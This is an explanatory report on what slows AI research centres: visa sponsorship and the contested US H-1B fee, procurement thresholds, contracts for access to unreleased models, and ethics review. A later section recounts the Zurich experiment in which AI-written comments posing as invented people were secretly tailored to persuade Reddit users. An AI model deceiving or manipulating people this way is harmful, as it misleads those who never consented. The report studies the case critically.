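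The J-1 is an exchange visa that research scholars can use for up to five years. The State Department authorises universities to run exchange programmes, so the university can issue the document a scholar needs to apply for the visa, without a petition to USCIS. The researcher pays $220 to register in the government's tracking system and $185 for the visa application. But a J-1 scholar cannot be a candidate for a tenure-track post. Some scholars must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence, for example if a government paid for their exchange. A centre that expects to keep someone long-term should check whether this rule applies before choosing the J-1.

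The US has no direct equivalent of the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). In an H-1B petition, the university must state whether it needs an export licence to share controlled technology with the researcher. A consulate can also hold a visa application for further security checks, with no deadline for completing them.

In the next example, a researcher in Turkey accepts a job at a US university, which pays for fast processing. The university's times and the four weeks at the consulate are assumptions, and consular waits vary widely between cities. All times are in weeks.

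| Step | Whose time | H-1B | J-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents and check eligibility | University | 3 | 3 |
| Certify wage and conditions | Government | 1.5 | – |
| Prepare and file the petition | University | 1 | – |
| Decide on the petition | Government | 3 | – |
| Interview and issue the visa | Government | 4 | 4 |
| Move to the US | Researcher | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **13.5** | **8** |

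### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that added a $100,000 fee to new H-1B petitions, about a hundred times what a nonprofit university normally pays. According to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025), the fee applied to petitions filed from 21 September. The proclamation made no general exception for universities, although the government could waive the fee in the national interest.

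A month later USCIS limited the fee to new petitions for people outside the US. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* explains that people renewing an H-1B, or changing to one from another visa while in the country, did not have to pay. Employment Law Worldview's *Update to the New $100,000 H-1B Fee* points out that this spared most first-time applicants in the annual lottery, who are students. A candidate finishing a doctorate in Boston therefore cost a university centre $100,000 less to hire than an equally good one in Berlin.

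Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. The Association of American Universities and the US Chamber of Commerce sued, but in December 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the president could impose it under his broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners; the plaintiffs appealed. A group of 20 states brought a separate case in Massachusetts and won in June 2026 (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). The judge held that the fee was an unlawful tax, which the Department of Homeland Security had no authority to collect.

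Universities then had to follow a rule that changed within days. The University of Michigan's *Federal judge blocks $100,000 fee for H-1B visa applications* (2026) announced the ruling on 8 June and its suspension on 12 June, which let the government charge the fee again. On 24 July an appeals court refused to keep the ruling on hold. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026) told departments that petitions could proceed as before the proclamation. A petition filed in early July could therefore have cost $100,000 more than the same petition filed in August.

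In January 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's public universities to stop filing new H-1B petitions until the end of May 2027 unless a state agency gave permission. A research centre at one of these universities could therefore be unable to use the visa even with the federal fee blocked.

President Trump extended the proclamation for another year in September 2026, but on 30 September a judge in a third case issued an injunction against the fee. By late November the department had suspended the fee while the litigation continued. A centre with a candidate abroad has good reason to file now, because a higher court could still restore it.

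The administration has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, but only for petitions that count towards the annual limit. As drafted, the fee would apply to AI companies and to any nonprofit that does not qualify for the exemption, but not to universities. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law ties immigration fees to the cost of processing.

### Lost offers and late starts

Official statistics give little idea of how many researchers centres lose this way. Skilled Worker applications from abroad fell by 42% in the year to October 2026, according to Home Office data in *UK Skilled Worker Visa Applications From Abroad Fall 42%* (2026). That figure covers every occupation and doesn't count candidates who turned down a job or started late. Applications can also fall because employers make fewer offers or the rules exclude more people. A centre could measure its own losses and delays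 by recording the dates of each offer, clearance, visa and first day of work.

### Avoiding or shortening the wait

The simplest way to avoid sponsorship is for the researcher to hold their own visa. Besides Global Talent, the UK offers the High Potential Individual visa to recent graduates of leading foreign universities. It lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate. Researchers can apply for it before getting ATAS clearance, but they can't start research that requires clearance until they have it. In its October 2026 Budget the government promised to open this visa to graduates of the world's top 150 institutions, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. In the US, foreign graduates of American universities can often work for one to three years on their student visas. However, a researcher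 who doesn't depend on the centre for a visa can leave more easily.

A researcher can also start remotely. ATAS covers work done in the UK, according to the University of Manchester's *Working with staff members*, so someone working in Bangalore needs no certificate. Export controls may still restrict what colleagues can send them. The researcher normally owes income tax where they live and work, and the university may have to register there as an employer, pay social security contributions and follow local employment law. Many universities will not do this for one person. Starting remotely works best for reading, theory and code that doesn't involve restricted data.

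A visiting appointment avoids sponsorship in the UK but suits fewer people. Academics can visit to do research for up to 12 months. They usually have to keep their job abroad, and the university can cover their expenses but can't put them on its payroll. They still need ATAS clearance before starting any research that requires it, and a stay of 183 days or more in a tax year makes them resident for UK tax. In the US, visiting scholars usually need a J-1, so the university still has to act as a sponsor.

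Finally, an employer in the researcher's own country can hire them and work with the centre under contract. The employer could be a partner university, a company that employs people on behalf of other organisations, or one of the outside charities that some centres use. It handles tax and employment law, and the researcher doesn't need a visa unless they want to move. But the centre must first arrange the contract through its own university. A UK university may also owe 20% VAT on the service, which it often cannot reclaim, so a £60,000 contract could cost £72,000.

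## Buying equipment and signing contracts

A centre can often buy a few hundred pounds' worth of computing the same day with a university card, but a purchase that requires a public competition can take months. Whether a competition is required depends mainly on the price, but also on the source of the money and the university's legal status. The time needed to reach agreements with funders, companies and other universities is harder to predict, because it depends on how many clauses the two sides dispute and how quickly each returns a draft.

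### Quotes, tenders and thresholds

For a small purchase, the university needs only one acceptable price. Above a set threshold, it must collect short written offers, called quotes, from several suppliers. Above a higher threshold, it must hold a tender, a formal competition in which the university publishes a specification, suppliers bid by a deadline, and it scores the bids.

In the US, the 2 CFR 200 regulations govern what universities buy with federal grant money. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* (2025) gives the current limits. A university can make a purchase of up to $15,000 without comparing quotes if it considers the price reasonable and keeps evidence for that view. For purchases above that and up to $350,000, it must get quotes from an adequate number of suppliers, a number it can usually set itself. Above $350,000, it must announce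 the purchase publicly, then either accept the lowest qualified sealed bid or choose the best proposal on price and other factors. The upper limit was $250,000 until October 2025. The University of Connecticut's *Uniform Guidance* predicts that the increase will mean fewer formal competitions.

Universities can set a stricter limit than $15,000 or a higher one. Under the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a university may certify a limit of up to $50,000 each year if, for example, it qualifies as low-risk after an audit. Three universities in Michigan could therefore treat the same $40,000 cloud computing order differently. Wayne State University's *Federal Office of Management & Budget (OMB) Procurement Standards for Federal Awards* sets the limit at $50,000, so a centre there could order without competing quotes. Michigan State University certified a limit of $25,000 for fiscal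 year 2025 and would require quotes. Michigan Tech's *External Sponsored Projects Procurement Guidelines* require at least two quotes for orders from $15,000 to $49,999.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has one main threshold for the goods and services that universities buy. The UK government's *PPN 023* (2025) sets it at £207,720 from January 2026 for public bodies outside central government, and LUPC's *New financial thresholds from 1 January 2026* confirms that this group includes universities. A contract's estimated value includes VAT, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Thresholds* (2026), so at 20% VAT a contract reaches the threshold at a price of £173,100 before tax.

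Fewer of the Act's duties apply to purchases below the threshold, but each university has its own rules for them. The University of Leicester lets a department accept a single written quote for purchases below £30,000. The University of Cambridge's *Procurement at the University* requires three written quotes from £1,000 and three tenders above £50,000. Cambridge makes an exception for its Marketplace, an online catalogue of suppliers that it has already checked and set up for payment. A department that finds what it needs there for less than £25,000 normally takes the listed price without seeking other offers.

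### Which universities and purchases the rules cover

Whether the US federal purchasing rules apply depends on whose money the centre is spending, while in Britain it depends on which university is buying. If a private foundation pays for a server at Michigan Tech, 2 CFR 200 does not apply, although state law or university policy may require similar steps. The Procurement Act applies to a large purchase at the University of Kent even if a private donor pays for it, because Kent gets at least half of its funding from public sources.

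Several British universities have concluded that the Act doesn't apply to them. The University of Oxford announced in The London Gazette that less than half of its income for the year to July 2026 would come from public sources, so the Act doesn't cover its contracts for that year. The University of Bath has been exempt since August 2022 and the University of Hertfordshire since April 2025, according to the latter's *Procurement Information*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says more universities are declaring themselves exempt as their private income rises. A university's status can change with its accounts, so a centre should check it each year. Scottish universities follow separate regulations.

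Before judging a complaint about slow purchasing, it helps to check the university's status under the Act. A centre at Oxford could not blame the Act for a slow purchase in the year to July 2026. The delay would have come from a funder's conditions or from the university's own rules, which Oxford can change.

An exempt university may still hold competitions because it needs to show donors and auditors that it spends money well. The University of Oxford's *Optional Tender Process* lets departments choose whether to hold a tender for purchases between £25,000 and £125,000. The University of Bath's *Notification that the University has opted out of the UK Procurement Act* reserves the right to follow the Act voluntarily for some purchases and to depart from its procedures when necessary. Exemption therefore saves a centre time only if the purchasing office uses the discretion it gives.

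The American rules could soon become stricter. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rewrite of 2 CFR 200. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026), universities would have to justify in writing any contract that reimburses a supplier's costs instead of fixing a price. Federal agencies would also have to include grant terms that maximise the use of American-made goods. That could complicate buying graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI experiments, because much of the supply comes from Taiwan. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) reports that Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rewrite before 11 December 2026, but that some agencies are already moving to adopt parts of it in their own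 policies.

### One purchase at two prices

Suppose a centre at a university covered by the Procurement Act wants two years of cloud computing, which it estimates will cost either £160,000 or £180,000 before VAT. With VAT, the totals are £192,000 and £216,000, so only the higher estimate is above the threshold.

Above the threshold, the university must advertise on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts. It must normally give suppliers at least 25 days to bid, even when they can download all the documents and submit online. After announcing the winner, it must wait eight working days before signing so that losing bidders can challenge the decision. The table rounds these two periods up to whole weeks. The other durations are assumptions. The cheaper purchase uses a simple competition under the university's own rules.

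| Step | £160,000 before VAT | £180,000 before VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | 2 | 2 |
| Agree the method and prepare documents | 1 | 3 |
| Suppliers prepare offers | 2 | 4 |
| Score the offers and approve the choice | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting period before signature | – | 2 |
| Sign, set up the supplier and issue the order | 2 | 2 |
| **Total weeks** | **9** | **16** |

Adding £20,000 of computing delays the centre's purchase by seven weeks. Even the 16-week estimate may be optimistic, because Kent wants six months' notice of any purchase likely to come near the threshold. The centre can't avoid the tender by ordering £160,000 of computing now and planning to add £20,000 later, because the university must estimate the value of the whole requirement. But the centre can write the specification while the funder is still considering the grant application.

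The last row covers several tasks that researchers tend to forget. The University of Oxford's *Award & manage contract* tells departments to keep a record of the whole competition, send rejection letters, set up any new supplier in the finance system and raise a purchase order.

### When a university can skip the competition

A university can buy without competition when only one supplier can meet the need (a sole-source purchase). Federal grant rules also allow this in an emergency too urgent for a public competition. Wanting to test a new AI model the week it is released is unlikely to count as such an emergency.

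Sole-source buying is easier to justify for access to a particular company's model than for GPUs, because no rival can offer the same model. Where cloud companies resell the model, the purchasing office may still reasonably ask for their prices. For GPUs, a centre may want to name a brand, but the Congressional Research Service lists naming a single brand, without accepting an equivalent, among the practices that restrict competition. A centre whose software works only on Nvidia chips should therefore describe the technical requirement and say what rewriting the software would cost.

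Sole-source buying avoids the wait for suppliers to bid, but it still requires paperwork. Michigan Tech requires a written justification with supporting documents for purchases as small as $15,000. The University of Alabama's *Sponsored Project & Grant-Funded Purchases* requires staff to document an analysis of the price or cost before going ahead with a purchase above $350,000.

These checks exist mainly to prevent fraud and favouritism. Under the federal grant rules, nobody with a real or apparent conflict of interest may help choose a supplier, and staff may not accept gifts from contractors. AI researchers often have friends, former colleagues or shares in the companies they buy from. Even an honest researcher may prefer a familiar supplier without noticing that another offers the same computing for less.

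### Subscriptions and overseas contractors

Some of the most awkward purchases are far too small for a tender. Suppose a centre wants ten subscriptions to an AI model at £200 a month each, and expects to keep them for two years. The monthly bill is £2,400 with VAT, but the two-year total is £57,600. Leicester counts VAT and possible extensions in a contract's value, so this purchase would exceed its limit for a single quote.

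The supplier's online terms are a contract, and a researcher who clicks "accept" may have no authority to sign it for the university. Someone may also need to check where the company stores the data and whether it can train its models on what researchers type. If the supplier takes only card payments, the university can't use its usual purchase orders and invoices, so some researchers pay with their own cards and claim the money back. This is quick, but the account belongs to the individual, and consumer terms may protect research data less well than business terms.

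Paying a contractor abroad can take even more work, though the sum is smaller. Suppose a centre wants to pay a translator in Kenya £400 to check test questions in Swahili. The finance office may need to confirm the translator's identity and bank details, check sanctions lists and decide how to treat the payment for tax. Checking bank details protects against a common fraud in which someone impersonates a supplier and asks the university to pay into a different account. But for a small job, these checks may take longer than the job itself. Using a translation agency that already supplies the university would avoid most of them, but the agency would charge a fee.

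### Cards, frameworks and shared clusters

A purchasing card is a payment card with a spending limit that a university issues to a member of staff. It works well for subscriptions and small amounts of cloud computing, because the centre doesn't have to raise an order or set up a supplier. The university checks the spending only afterwards, which is a reasonable risk for a £200 bill but not for a £50,000 one.

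Framework contracts can speed up larger purchases. A purchasing body runs one competition, chooses several suppliers and agrees terms with them. Universities can then hold a shorter competition among those suppliers or, if the framework allows, order directly from one. According to CPC's *Procurement Regulations*, the Act's publication rules still apply to large orders under a framework. The list of suppliers may also be a few years old, so a newer company with cheaper GPUs may not be on it.

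Universities outside procurement law may be unable to use some frameworks. The University of Cambridge was not a public body under the previous procurement regulations. It told departments at the time that it did not support the frameworks of Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing body, partly because it could not guarantee that it would follow the frameworks' competition rules.

A centre that needs GPUs for several years may do better to share a cluster, a large group of linked computers, than to buy its own. The Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, gets a much lower price per GPU by buying in bulk, and handles installation and maintenance. Affiliated faculty can contribute to the annual purchase if they put in at least $300,000, which they can spread over three financial years. A contributor who pays for 5% of a year's equipment gets a credit equal to 5%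 of its computing power for as long as the equipment works, normally about five years.

This arrangement saves money more reliably than it saves time. Kempner does not promise a date for ordering or installing new equipment, and a contribution gives no priority in the queue. Its scheduling system guarantees each group a fair share averaged over several months, so a large job may have to wait. Researchers can apply to reserve many GPUs for a special project, but Kempner may avoid scheduling reservations in the two weeks before major conference deadlines. Projects on the cluster must also make their work openly available unless Kempner approves an exception in advance, which could be difficult for a team studying dangerous capabilities. A shared cluster can run only models that researchers can download, so the centre still needs access from a company to test its closed model.

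### Why research agreements take so long

Researchers can do many studies of closed models with a paid account on standard terms. A centre that wants an unreleased model, internal data or a partner's staff time usually has to negotiate an agreement, as it does for most grants and joint projects. The *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2022), written for the UK's business department (BEIS), identified contracts and collaboration agreements as a major source of delay. It attributed this mainly to universities preferring their own wording to standard forms.

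The UK has two sets of standard contracts. The Brunswick agreements are for projects between universities or similar nonprofit bodies, and cover research collaboration, shared materials and studentships. The Lambert toolkit is for projects between universities and companies, and includes seven model agreements for two parties and four for larger groups.

Some of the reluctance to use the standard contracts was reasonable, because the original versions did not cover later changes such as Brexit, new data protection law and the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government block some deals. But the reviewers also found "endemic risk aversion" and long negotiations over fairly minor details. Universities often asked to change standard contracts even when the funder's terms prohibited it. The problems were worse at universities without a specialist research contracts team, because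 general or commercial lawyers were less familiar with the contracts and more likely to dispute them.

The review is good evidence that people across UK research see contracts as a problem, but its chapter on managing grants doesn't include measurements of how long negotiations take.

A small dispute can cause a long delay. If each side takes two weeks to return a draft and they need three full exchanges to settle one clause, the clause takes 12 weeks. A one-hour call could settle it in the first week, provided that both people on the call have the authority to agree.

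### Negotiating access to an AI model

Suppose an AI company offers a centre free access to an unreleased model, along with records of users' conversations. The centre wants to test how well the model can persuade people of false beliefs. The company's lawyers send a draft agreement, and the university's research office objects to five clauses.

The first clause gives the company ownership of all results, including the test questions. This would stop the centre from using its own test on a rival's model. Contracts commonly solve this by letting each side keep what it brought to the project, while the university owns the results and licenses them to the company. Here the licence also needs to bar the company from training its next model on the test questions, because a good score may then show only that the questions were in the model's training data.

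The company also wants to approve any paper before publication. Most universities refuse a veto, because an academic who can publish only favourable findings can't do independent research. They often accept a review period of 30 to 60 days, during which the company can ask them to remove confidential information. If the contract defines confidential information to include everything the researchers learn about the model's behaviour, the company can effectively veto the paper. A short delay can be justified, for example to let the company fix a dangerous weakness before anyone describes it in public.

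US export rules also give American universities a reason to protect their right to publish. The rules exempt much of the research that a university is free to publish, so a university that lets a company veto publication could lose the exemption. It might then need a licence before some of its foreign researchers could work on the project.

Liability is difficult to agree on because a leak of the model or its users' data could cost the company more than the centre's entire budget. The company may ask for an indemnity, a promise that the university will cover its losses if a researcher causes such a leak. Universities usually try to cap their liability at the value of the contract, but access here is free, so the cap would be zero and the company would have little reason to accept it. The two sides could instead agree a fixed sum that the university's insurance covers. They could also reduce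 the risk by keeping the model on the company's computers. Some American public universities can't agree to an indemnity at all, because state law prohibits it.

The governing law clause decides which country's or state's law applies to a dispute, and another clause usually decides which courts hear it. A Californian company and an English university will each prefer their own. Some parties leave the question open, and others agree that whoever sues must do so in the other side's courts. Unless the university is legally barred from accepting foreign law, arguing over these clauses is rarely worth a month's delay on a small project, because a lawsuit is unlikely.

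Data protection deserves more time, because the users and research volunteers take no part in the negotiations. UK and European law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. The BEIS review found that disputes over these roles were common. In this example, if the centre sends volunteers' conversations to the model and the company only returns replies, the company may be a processor. If it also keeps the conversations to improve its products, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The simplest solution is often to share less. The centre might not need the users' conversations, or the company could remove names and other identifying details before sending them.

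Agreements with funders and other universities raise many of the same issues. A foundation may want the results to be freely available while a company partner wants them kept confidential, and the centre can't sign both agreements until one of them changes its terms. Some universities turn down money they find too hard to accept, as Oxford did with a forecasting grant.

### Standard forms and master agreements

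Standard forms should save time, because lawyers who know a document don't need to read it from the beginning. The BEIS reviewers recommended using them wherever possible and said this was faster, but they did not compare negotiation times with and without them. They listed saving time, money and effort among the Lambert toolkit's objectives but gave no figures for how much it had saved.

Even a comparison of signing dates could mislead, because universities probably use standard forms most often for simple projects with familiar partners, whose contracts would be agreed quickly anyway. A fair test would compare similar projects, or have a research office offer the standard form first on a random selection of them. Until someone does this, the case for standard forms rests on a plausible argument and the experience of contract negotiators. That is enough to justify trying them, since an office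 can always return to its own wording. Standard forms will help less with contracts for access to an unreleased model, because the Lambert forms are not specific to any industry and would need extra terms on matters such as training on test questions.

A centre that works repeatedly with one partner can ask its university for a master agreement. The two sides settle the general terms once, then add a short document for each project with the tasks, people and budget. Suppose a separate agreement takes 12 weeks, while a master agreement takes 20 weeks and each project under it takes two more. The first project would start ten weeks later than under a separate agreement, and every later one would start ten weeks sooner. A master agreement is therefore a poor choice for a single urgent study, unless the centre signs a short separate contract for that study while it negotiates the master agreement.

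Some universities also let work begin before the contract is final. The reviewers recommended "Trusted Funder" policies, under which a university starts spending at its own risk because it expects a reliable funder to pay. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research tried to encourage something similar by promising, in a letter of intent, to provide funding once both sides agreed terms, but very few institutions were willing to start setting up their studies based on that letter.

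## Ethics review of AI studies

A research centre usually needs an ethics board's approval to test how an AI model affects people, but not to test the model on its own. In the US, approval typically takes ten days to three weeks for a low-risk study. A study that goes to the full board takes about six weeks, and longer at some universities. These waits are short compared with those for hiring or visas, but the centre may have to return to the board whenever it changes the study, which it often has reason to do when a new AI model comes out.

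### Which AI studies need approval

Under US federal rules, a project needs review if it is research on human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if the researcher collects information about them by interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information. The rules apply to federally funded work, but many universities review privately funded studies in much the same way.

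Running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, involves no human subjects. Paying people to attack a model's safeguards or rate its answers often involves none either, because the centre is collecting information about the model. The testers become human subjects if the centre also studies them, for example to learn whether reading violent text upsets them. Timing skilled people on tasks to compare them with AI probably needs review too.

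Boards differ, so the table below is only a guide.

| Study | Likely treatment at a US university |
|---|---|
| Run a model on a benchmark | No review |
| Pay people to rate a model's answers | Often no review |
| Survey adults anonymously about their use of AI | Exempt |
| Adults agree to a short, harmless debate with a chatbot | Exempt or expedited |
| Analyse private conversations that identify the users | Usually expedited |
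| Use AI to persuade people who don't know they are in a study | Expedited or full board |
| Test whether AI helps novices plan a dangerous task | Expedited or full board |

The last row describes an uplift study. Researchers might give half the volunteers an AI model and the other half only a search engine, then have experts score each group's plans for a laboratory procedure. The volunteers are the human subjects, but the people most at risk are those whom someone could later harm with the same knowledge. Under the federal rules, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a research risk. It could therefore approve the treatment of the volunteers without judging whether the paper would help an attacker, and a biosafety or security committee may have to consider that separately.

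Many researchers assume they can freely analyse public posts on social media. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Researchers who post replies to see how people react are running an experiment on those people.

### Exempt, expedited and full board

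The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026) defines the three levels of review that US ethics boards use. Experienced staff check that an exempt study fits one of the exempt categories in the rules. At least one board member reviews an expedited study, which must carry no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life. The full board meets to discuss anything riskier.

The name "exempt" is slightly misleading, since most universities don't let researchers decide for themselves that a study qualifies. The exempt categories include many surveys and interviews, and brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance. An experiment of this kind that involves deception is exempt only if the participants have agreed that they may be misled.

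Few studies reach the full board. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, lists 67% of applications as exempt, 23% as expedited and 3% as full board. Of the new studies Indiana University received in the nine months to March 2025, 75% were exempt, 20% were expedited and 6% went to the full board.

UK universities each set their own levels of ethics review. Typically the researcher fills in a checklist, a departmental reviewer or small panel handles low-risk projects, and a research ethics committee considers the rest. A project that raises no concerns on the checklist may need only a signature. This resembles the American division between expedited and full-board review. Studies that recruit patients through the National Health Service (NHS) usually go to an NHS committee. *Exploring cultural imaginaries of robots with children with brittle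 bone disease* describes a doctoral project that needed both university and NHS approval. The University of Sheffield decided within 10 days, but NHS approval took far longer than the student had expected. An AI centre that recruits from the general public can normally avoid the NHS process.

### How long review takes

The best American benchmark comes from AAHRPP, the body that accredits universities' systems for protecting research participants. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* lists AAHRPP's national medians for 2022 alongside the university's own times. The table adds figures from the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time* and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*. Times are median calendar days from submission to approval.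 A range shows the lowest and highest quarterly or monthly median.

| Where and when | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited US programmes, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana, July 2024 to March 2025 | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| Michigan, health and behavioural sciences, year to June 2025 | 10.5 | 33 | 55 |
| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
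| Mount Sinai, 2025 | – | 45 | 73 |

The Michigan figures are averages of four quarterly medians. Two of the five rows come from medical schools, whose studies are often more complicated than a study of people talking to a chatbot, so Indiana and Michigan are better guides for an AI centre. Since its 2024 statistics, AAHRPP has counted the time until the researchers have made every change the board requires, so newer national figures may look slower than the 2022 ones even if reviews take no longer than before.

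Median review times don't show how long the slowest studies take. In one quarter at Indiana, the median full-board study took 14 days but the mean was 37, so a few studies must have waited much longer. Review times also change from year to year. Full reviews by Michigan's health and behavioural board took 157.5 days in the year to June 2022 and 62 days the year after. Its expedited reviews slowed from 18 days in 2024 to 33 in 2025. A centre should ask its own board for recent figures before it promises a funder a start date.

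At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow by about 7% in 10 days and 30% in 42 days. Ethics review can explain only a small part of the lag in published research, since a full-board review of the 2022 median length would account for a seventh of the 299-day lag before submission that Gabashvili found.

### Who spends the time

The board is responsible for only part of the wait. Mount Sinai's dashboard separates the days an application spends with the board office from the days it spends with the researchers, the sponsor or other reviewers. In 2025 the medians for expedited studies were 20 days with the office and 25 elsewhere, and for full-board studies 40 and 33. The dashboard doesn't show how much of the time elsewhere was spent with the researchers.

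During the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee reached a first decision on studies that needed full-committee review in a median of 6 working days, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. The WHO officer responsible for the study then took 7 working days to answer the committee's questions, and the committee took 4 more to approve the answers.

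A centre can shorten its share of the wait by deciding in advance who will answer the board's questions. If researchers at Mount Sinai took 15 of those 25 days to reply, replying in two days instead would cut the expedited wait from 45 days to 32, even if the board worked no faster.

### Is review out of proportion to the risk?

Critics argue that boards delay harmless studies and rarely find anything wrong with them. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence for this view, although its conclusion is more favourable to the boards. The paper reviews the boards' documents on 194 Covid studies from six institutions. For 150 studies, the documents were plain approval letters. Of the other 44 studies, 42 had routine faults such as missing attachments, incomplete staff lists or forms that contradicted each other.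 The boards raised a general ethical concern about only 15 studies, or 8% of the total.

Boards also take very different amounts of time to review the same study. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that when researchers sent two protocols to 34 boards, the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, with a median of 38.5. No board objected to either study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study with a standard protocol at 14 hospitals. Thirteen had it reviewed separately, and none of the reviews changed the protocol or the consent form, so twelve of the thirteen seem to have added nothing for participants.

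Review can still be useful when boards approve studies without changes. Researchers write safer protocols because they know a board will read them, and the documents don't record the studies they never proposed. A working system would also raise few ethical objections if most studies are harmless. The evidence is stronger for speeding up checks on routine studies than for abolishing them.

The pandemic showed that faster review was possible. Eleven US institutions reviewed 822 Covid studies between March and May 2020, and their full-board reviews took an average of 15.8 days. An earlier survey of 55 accredited institutions, cited by Taylor and colleagues, found an average of 40.3 days. Of the 14 institutions that described their methods, nine put Covid studies ahead of everything else and six held extra or more frequent meetings. These institutions were volunteers from a group of leaders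 in the field, and they had paused most other in-person research. Giving an AI centre's studies priority would make other studies wait longer.

A separate fast track does not guarantee a faster review. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* followed 16 studies meant to inform governments during Covid. Ethics review was their slowest approval, at a median of 50 days, and the 12 teams that used an expedited route did not get decisions any faster. The teams blamed infrequent meetings and reviewers' unfamiliarity with this type of research, among other things. An AI centre might face the second problem at a university whose ethics board has never reviewed an uplift study.

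Before an application reaches a reviewer, software could catch many of the routine faults that Taylor and colleagues found. A board could test an AI screening tool by using it on a random half of applications, then comparing the two halves on days to approval and the number of ethical problems that reviewers missed. It would need to measure both because an application with no routine faults can still describe a harmful study.

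### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The case for review is that it protects people who can't protect themselves and keeps the public willing to take part in research. A 2025 scandal tested the arguments for and against review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The University of Lausanne puts the total at nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 threads, and the researchers said they had used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

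Some of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers* describes how a second AI read users' past posts and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the comments could be tailored to them. The researchers' instructions to that AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Neither the users, the forum's moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment. The researchers found the AI three to six times more successful than people at changing minds.

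The plan had gone to the ethics committee of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The study was the only one of four to use AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants beforehand and broke the forum's ban on AI bots.

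They could do so because the committee's recommendations were not legally binding. Swiss law requires approval for many medical studies, but according to University of Zurich guidance, research on mental processes in healthy people generally falls outside the Human Research Act.

The university's position changed as criticism grew. It first told the moderators that the project gave important insights and that the risks were "minimal", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had warned the lead researcher. The university later said that this researcher, who had submitted the study, had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. If so, nobody at the university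 was supervising the study.

The case gives little support to the complaint that review is slow. About seven months passed between the application and the first comments on Reddit, but there is no sign that the committee held up the study. The case does suggest that review can detect real problems, since the committee identified the two main ones in advance. This did not protect Reddit's users, because the researchers were free to ignore the committee's advice. A quick, binding decision would have protected them better than further study by a committee that could only advise.

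Ethics review also has limits that giving boards more power wouldn't remove. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out when research without consent can be acceptable. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be impossible to answer by another method, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, but admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. In addition to the researchers' description of an AI study, a board should therefore ask to see sample conversations and a list of things the model must not do.

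Because the researchers had ignored the committee, they ended up deciding not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university promised to investigate but does not appear to have published any findings. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

The University of Zurich's *Checklist für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) asks whether a study might conflict with the norms or rules of a platform whose members take part. Researchers may depart from these norms or rules but must justify doing so. A nearly identical form, the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), lacks this question. A "yes" on the 2022 form made an application mandatory, while a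 "yes" on the 2026 form only makes one "recommended". The wording of the older form suggests that it is also Zurich's. If so, the faculty has added a useful question but weakened the effect of answering "yes".

### When a new model comes out in mid-study

Suppose the centre plans to recruit 600 paid volunteers over six months for the persuasion study described in the first section. Each agrees to a 15-minute debate with a chatbot that may mislead them, and learns afterwards which claims were false. The board approves a protocol that names one model. After 300 volunteers have taken part, the developer releases a successor to that model.

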